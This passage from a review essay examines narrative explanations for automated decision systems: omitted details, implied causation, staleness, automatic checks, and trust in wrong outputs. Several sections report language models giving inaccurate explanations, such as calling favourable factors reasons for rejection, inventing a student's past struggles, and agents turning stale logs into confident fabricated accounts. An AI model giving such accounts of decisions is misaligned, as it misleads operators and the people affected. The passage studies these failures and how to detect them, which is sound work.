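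The cues didn't significantly shorten the time to the first decision after an interruption, a measure close to the one Hodgetts and colleagues used. For complex decisions, the typical time was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, but individual times varied widely. The study therefore gives some evidence that selective cues improve a mission's outcome, but none that they speed up recovery. It didn't compare the cues with a full change table.

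Jei and colleagues report that 88% of the students didn't notice the cues, and suggest that information can influence decisions without people being aware of it. In the interviews, however, one student described seeing a message that an aircraft had been destroyed and then checking the map to see whether it had been in a critical area. Students like this one clearly used the messages. Others may have done so too without realising that the messages appeared in only one of the trials, which would be a simpler explanation. Nobody complained that the cues were annoying, as people often do about pop-ups and flashing warnings.

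An eye tracker detects where people look, but the earlier experiments showed that busy people often look at a change without taking it in. The software would treat such a change as seen and give no alert. It could instead wait for a response, such as a click on the aircraft, but an operator may understand a change and decide to do nothing about it. Like CHEX's trip wires, the software also needs a list of critical changes in advance, so it can miss changes that matter only in combination.

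### What this means for stories

None of these experiments tested a narrative explanation, so applying their results to one is an inference. A narrative also takes time to hear. The full account of the fuel example is about 100 words long, which takes around 40 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. In the simulation that Hodgetts and colleagues used, students made a decision every four or five seconds. An operator working at that pace who stopped to listen would miss eight to ten decisions to learn about one withdrawn task.

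Operators might not have to stop what they are doing to follow a spoken story, since speech leaves the eyes free and could compete less with a radar screen than a table does. The small buzzer test by Smith and colleagues also gives no reason to think that an animated presenter is especially tiring. But control rooms are already full of speech, and an operator can't listen properly to a narrator and a colleague on the radio at once. AIM's first version also surrounded the voice with visual displays, each of which is another thing to look at or decide to ignore. The students with the timeline did worse although they hardly looked at it.

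Timing is a harder problem. AIM's stories are mainly for operators returning from another task, which is when Hodgetts and colleagues would remove extra displays. Yet they also conclude that people returning to a changing situation can't rely on remembering where they left off and have to build a new mental model. They think support systems should help with this, and a good story is meant to provide that help. It would probably have to be very short at first, perhaps one sentence with the new state and the most urgent consequence, with the background available once the operator has caught up.

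Software could also use an eye tracker to decide which background to include. In the radio relay case, it could mention the aircraft near the edge of its range only to operators who hadn't looked at it. This would save time for those who already understood the situation. But if an operator had glanced at the aircraft without noticing the problem, the story would leave out why the patrol vehicle had gone.

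## Whether a shortened account stays true to what happened

An account short enough for a busy operator has to leave out most of the events. It may satisfy the operator and still mislead, because an account can be easy to follow without being complete or correct. The system may cut a detail that matters, present an input that made no difference as the cause, or make up a reason. An account that was correct when written may also be out of date by the time the operator acts on it.

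### Details lost in shortening

AIM's generator can cut any branch of its story and still produce coherent text. Cunningham and colleagues concede that a cut version may keep the key points but miss details that would help the operator understand a result and trust it to the right degree. Coherence also makes an omission harder to notice. When BT-45 left out a jump in a baby's blood oxygen, hospital staff could tell that something was wrong because the remaining sentences made no sense.

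Suppose the operator in the fuel example hears only that the system has withdrawn the task because a wind forecast cut the aircraft's range to 90 km. This is true but incomplete. An operator who hasn't seen the hazard report will watch the wind and won't know that the task would also come back if the hazard cleared, since 90 km is still enough for the original 80 km route.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured this kind of loss in software that scores loan applications and has a language model explain each score. The software passes only the four strongest factors to the language model. In the cases they examined, those four carried 72.3% of the total attribution on average, so more than a quarter was missing from the model's input. The software also relied heavily on a loan grade that already reflects an applicant's past defaults. The defaults ranked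 16th of 17 inputs, so an explanation built from the attributions would mention the grade but not the defaults. An operator who is told about the last step of a cascade but not the event that started it has much the same problem.

Shortening needn't lose this much. In *NEURON* (2026), language models wrote clinical explanations from retrieved sources, and these mentioned inputs carrying about 94% of the total attribution. However, operators also need information that isn't an input, such as the fact that losing contact with an aircraft near a hostile craft is serious. That fact has no attribution, so a story could omit it and still score 100% on this measure.

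Under a word limit, adding one sentence also leaves less room for others. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had language models explain adverse decisions, such as a rejected law school application, in no more than 250 words. One model often added that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Its law-school explanations mentioned 10.7% of the inputs outside the top three when they included this disclaimer, and 23.6% when they did not. Safety notices could similarly take space from useful detail in an operator's account.

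### An input the system used but didn't need

A provenance record shows that the software used an input, but not that the output would have been different without it. *IoXT* (Georgiades, 2026), a proposal for explaining networks of sensors and machines, states explicitly that a link in such a record shows participation, not causation. A generator that follows the links and joins the events with "so" therefore implies causation that the record does not establish.

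In all three versions of the fuel example in the table, the hazard report and the wind forecast arrive together and the system withdraws the task. The provenance record has the same links each time, because the planner used both updates and then produced a list without the task.

| | Original example | Less range at the start | Longer detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | Route 80 km, range 100 km | Route 80 km, range 88 km | Route 80 km, range 100 km |
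| After the updates | Route 95 km, range 90 km | Route 95 km, range 78 km | Route 110 km, range 90 km |
| Rerun with the old route | Offered | Withdrawn | Offered |
| Rerun with the old range | Offered | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| Accurate explanation | Only both changes together removed the task | Either change alone would have removed it | The detour removed it and the wind made no difference |

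The two reruns are a counterfactual test in which the software restores one input to its old value, reapplies the rule and checks whether the task returns. With the longer detour, this test would prevent a generator from giving the wind as a reason, even though the record shows that the planner used the forecast.

This check restores one old value at a time, as some attribution methods do, so it misses both causes when either alone would have removed the task. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) gives the example of a private who acts on a general's signal, with a major's signal as a backup. Removing the general's signal changes nothing, because the major's takes over. The software also has to restore several inputs together to catch such cases, though a generator could limit the work by testing only the causes that will be named in its account.

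Checking each link in a cascade separately doesn't establish that the first event caused the last. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which deals with neural networks, explains that an output can depend on a middle step, and the middle step on an input, without the output depending on the input. Suppose a hazard report lengthens a route, so the planner assigns an aircraft with a longer range, which keeps the task on the list. Both steps are correct, but the task would have stayed on the list without the hazard report, so the report isn't why it is there.

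A chain is safer to shorten if the first event can affect the last only through the middle step. AIM's radio relay seems to fit, because the aircraft's drift affected the patrol vehicle only through the policy checker's alert. In a more tangled cascade, the generator would have to change the first input and rerun everything after it.

This requires knowing what each component calculates. *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (2010) shows that a provenance record can serve as a causal model if each processing step has a known function. It also finds that the informal rules people had proposed for drawing conclusions from such records conflict with a leading formal definition of cause, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. AIM's recorder stores messages but not functions, so it can't run the check alone. Until it can, the generator could word its stories more cautiously. For example, it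 could write "the planner used a new wind forecast," which is accurate in all three versions of the fuel example, instead of "because of a new wind forecast," which is wrong in one.

### Made-up reasons

People also explain automated decisions without knowing the reasons for them. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean shared-ride service run by Hyundai. Software sets the route and changes it as new requests come in. Passengers ask the driver why, but drivers have little training in how the software decides and little access to its logic. After a new pickup changed the route, one driver would tell passengers that somebody else had joined the ride. Another explained that the service pools riders, so routes change. A third told them this was the most efficient route overall.

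All three accounts may often be true, but a driver can only see that there is a new pickup, not check whether the route is the most efficient. The drivers also had a reason to sound convincing, because passengers rate them and may distrust a driver who has no good answer. Sohn and colleagues warn that such explanations can differ from the system's logic, but they didn't compare the explanations with the software's reasons, so it is unknown how often this happened. An operator who has to tell a commander why a vehicle has turned round, without knowing the reason, is in a similar position.

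Language models can do the same thing much faster. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to catch the errors automatically. Its narrator, a language model, takes the inputs with the largest effect on a prediction, along with each one's value and attribution, and describes them in a few sentences. A grader using the same model compares the text with the original list. It scores accuracy, completeness and fluency, which here means how closely the text matches the style of examples written by the user. A word count provides a fourth score, for conciseness. If a narrative scores badly, the system can show an ordinary graph instead.

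The grader's judgments of accuracy matched human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives. However, the researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions on those same narratives until agreement reached at least 95%, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Explingo's results suggest that making an account more concise can make it less accurate. Without any style examples, the narrator scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 0.9 for conciseness. Giving it one handwritten example to imitate raised conciseness to 3.7 but lowered accuracy to 3.3. Zytek and colleagues report that a better mix of examples brought accuracy back to 3.8, but their scores for the nine separate datasets average only about 3.2. Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes. The grader marked every narrative in one dataset as inaccurate, probably because the narratives used phrases like "the larger file size" and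 it had no typical size for comparison.

More recently, Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain the same 400 adverse decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school, giving them the three strongest inputs for each. Another language model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and the researchers compared those claims with the original data.

| Language model | Values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
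|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The models rarely got a figure wrong, so an operator who checked only the numbers in a story would miss most of the errors. In 86% of the errors about whether an input helped or hurt a person's case, the model presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". The smaller models made this error with more than half of the favourable inputs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%. Newer models may well do better still.

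A model can make things up when information has been left out. In a third of the cases about remedial classes, all three inputs on the list favoured the student, but the system had still assigned the classes because its threshold was only a 10% risk of failing. Two of the models presented favourable facts as unfavourable, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". They could have explained the decision honestly, since their instructions included both the risk and the threshold. A generator that has to explain why a task was withdrawn could make the same mistake if its shortened record contains nothing unfavourable.

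Pratama and Tseng examined one narrative closely. An applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000, and the software estimated a 94% risk of default. The narrative omitted the size of the loan, by far the strongest factor. It also stated that the applicant's age, income and business venture all increased the risk, although the attributions showed all three reducing it. The text read well and would have passed a casual review. This was a single case from a very small language model, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

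### Accounts that go out of date

In the fuel example, the full story ends with the statement that the task will return if the range recovers to 95 km. If a second hazard report then lengthens the route to 105 km, that statement becomes false but may stay on the screen. Old messages can also end up in new stories. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents four fabrications in a working system of AI agents. In all four, the surrounding software had given the language model polluted input, such as old alerts and error logs, and the model turned it into a confident account.

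Explanations can also become less accurate as conditions drift away from the model's training data. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested this with a detector for fraudulent card payments. He trained it on the earliest 60% of a set of transactions and divided the rest into four later periods. To test an explanation, he replaced the five inputs it ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. If those inputs drove the decision, the score should change a lot.

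The effect of replacing the top five inputs shrank by 9.1% between the first period and the last for a detector that stayed the same. The explanations may not have become worse. Those inputs' share of the total importance also fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.17, which would have reduced the effect even if the explanations were perfect.

The result for model updates is clearer. Ozechi also trained new detectors on later data and tested the original detector's explanations on them. The inputs identified by the old explanations had 72% to 77% as much effect on the score as those identified by new ones, and about 14 to 16 times as much as inputs picked at random. The gap between old and new explanations didn't widen over time. An old explanation therefore seems to remain a rough guide after an update, but the system should write a new one if the operator needs to know why the current version did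 something. Ozechi used only one dataset and one type of detector.

An investigator may have the opposite need, to explain an old decision after the system has changed. Georgiades proposes that a system store its state at the time of each action:

*X*ₜ = {*S*ₜ, *N*ₜ, *M*ₜ, Πₜ, *A*ₜ, *C*ₜ}

Here *S* is the state of the sensors, *N* the communications, *M* the model, Π the policy that turns the model's output into a decision, *A* the equipment that carries out the decision, and *C* the context, such as the configuration. The system would keep a compact record during normal operation and preserve the full record for the relevant period after an incident, much like a flight recorder.

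Georgiades also defines a score for whether the record of an action is complete:

completeness = verified links / required links

A critical action should score 1, or the system should mark its record as incomplete. Otherwise, an account built on a partial record would look the same as one built on a full record. If someone later finds that a sensor was faulty, they can also follow the same links forward to every action that used its readings.

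In the fuel example, where a rule changed overnight, such a record would show that the new rule was in force when the task disappeared. Georgiades hasn't tested the proposal and leaves open how much storage, bandwidth and energy it would need.

### Expandable detail, links and automatic checks

Cunningham and colleagues' timeline lets the operator click on an event to see what the first view left out. Defenders of short accounts could point to this feature, but the researchers haven't tested with users whether it corrects a misleading summary. An operator who already has a satisfying explanation about the wind also has little reason to look for a hazard report.

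Another option is to link each sentence to the entry in the record that supports it. This would expose many invented reasons, because a claim that the area had become dangerous, for example, would have no supporting entry. The evidence that links help is thin and indirect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers more, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Links to a machine's log may not work as well, since a log entry is harder to read than an ordinary source. They also don't reveal what the account leaves out.

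Researchers have tested automatic checking the most, though on texts and not on operators' decisions. The checker in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each input's value, direction and rank from a narrative, compares them with the original attributions, and reports any mismatch so that the system can correct the text. Pratama and Tseng propose three simple checks:

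- Every factor in the text must be on the list that the language model received.
- The text must give the right direction for each factor.
- The text must mention the strongest factor.

Their loan narrative failed all three, and a system with these checks would have shown a fixed template instead.

*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) tests language models that look for errors in summaries of software faults. The best model scored 0.836 out of 1 at identifying the type of error, but missing information was harder to detect than invented text. A list of required facts, like Pratama and Tseng's rule about the strongest factor, avoids this problem if designers know in advance what the operator will need.

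A system can also prevent some errors by selecting the evidence before it writes. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on language models and computer logs, reports that the most effective summarisers group the log entries, select the important ones and write from those, which is close to what AIM does. This gives the language model less opportunity to invent details, but every later check will miss any mistakes made during selection.

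### Trust in wrong outputs

A misleading account does less harm if operators treat it with caution, so it matters whether fluent explanations make people more willing to accept a wrong output. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 online participants, who predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and didn't significantly change the accuracy of their decisions.

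*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a later experiment, reports slightly more favourable results. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect on acceptance didn't differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that the explanations helped people tell the two apart. They may just have made people more willing to agree. That would improve the average result if a system is usually right, but it wouldn't help when the advice is wrong and the operator needs to object.

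*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. This is one reason to prefer short accounts, even though they leave more out.

Text explanations mislead some people less often than charts do. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looks at cases in which the AI was wrong and disagreed with a person's first choice. With a text explanation, people with no AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced people. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did, in 59.0% of cases. Trained operators may be more like the experienced group, though people with general AI experience don't necessarily know when a particular system fails.

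Even a narrative that matches its record exactly can give false reassurance if the record is wrong. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Language models standing in for people judged whether each forecast was reliable, so the results only hint at what operators would do. For some forecasts, the researchers had corrupted the past consumption figures. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts when they had no narrative, but only 15% when they had one.

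The narratives were supposed to describe the software's calculation, and they made it seem sensible although its input figures were false. In the fuel example, a faulty sensor could report a range of 90 km for an aircraft that can fly 100 km. A narrative about the withdrawal would then pass every check against the record. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing users a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.
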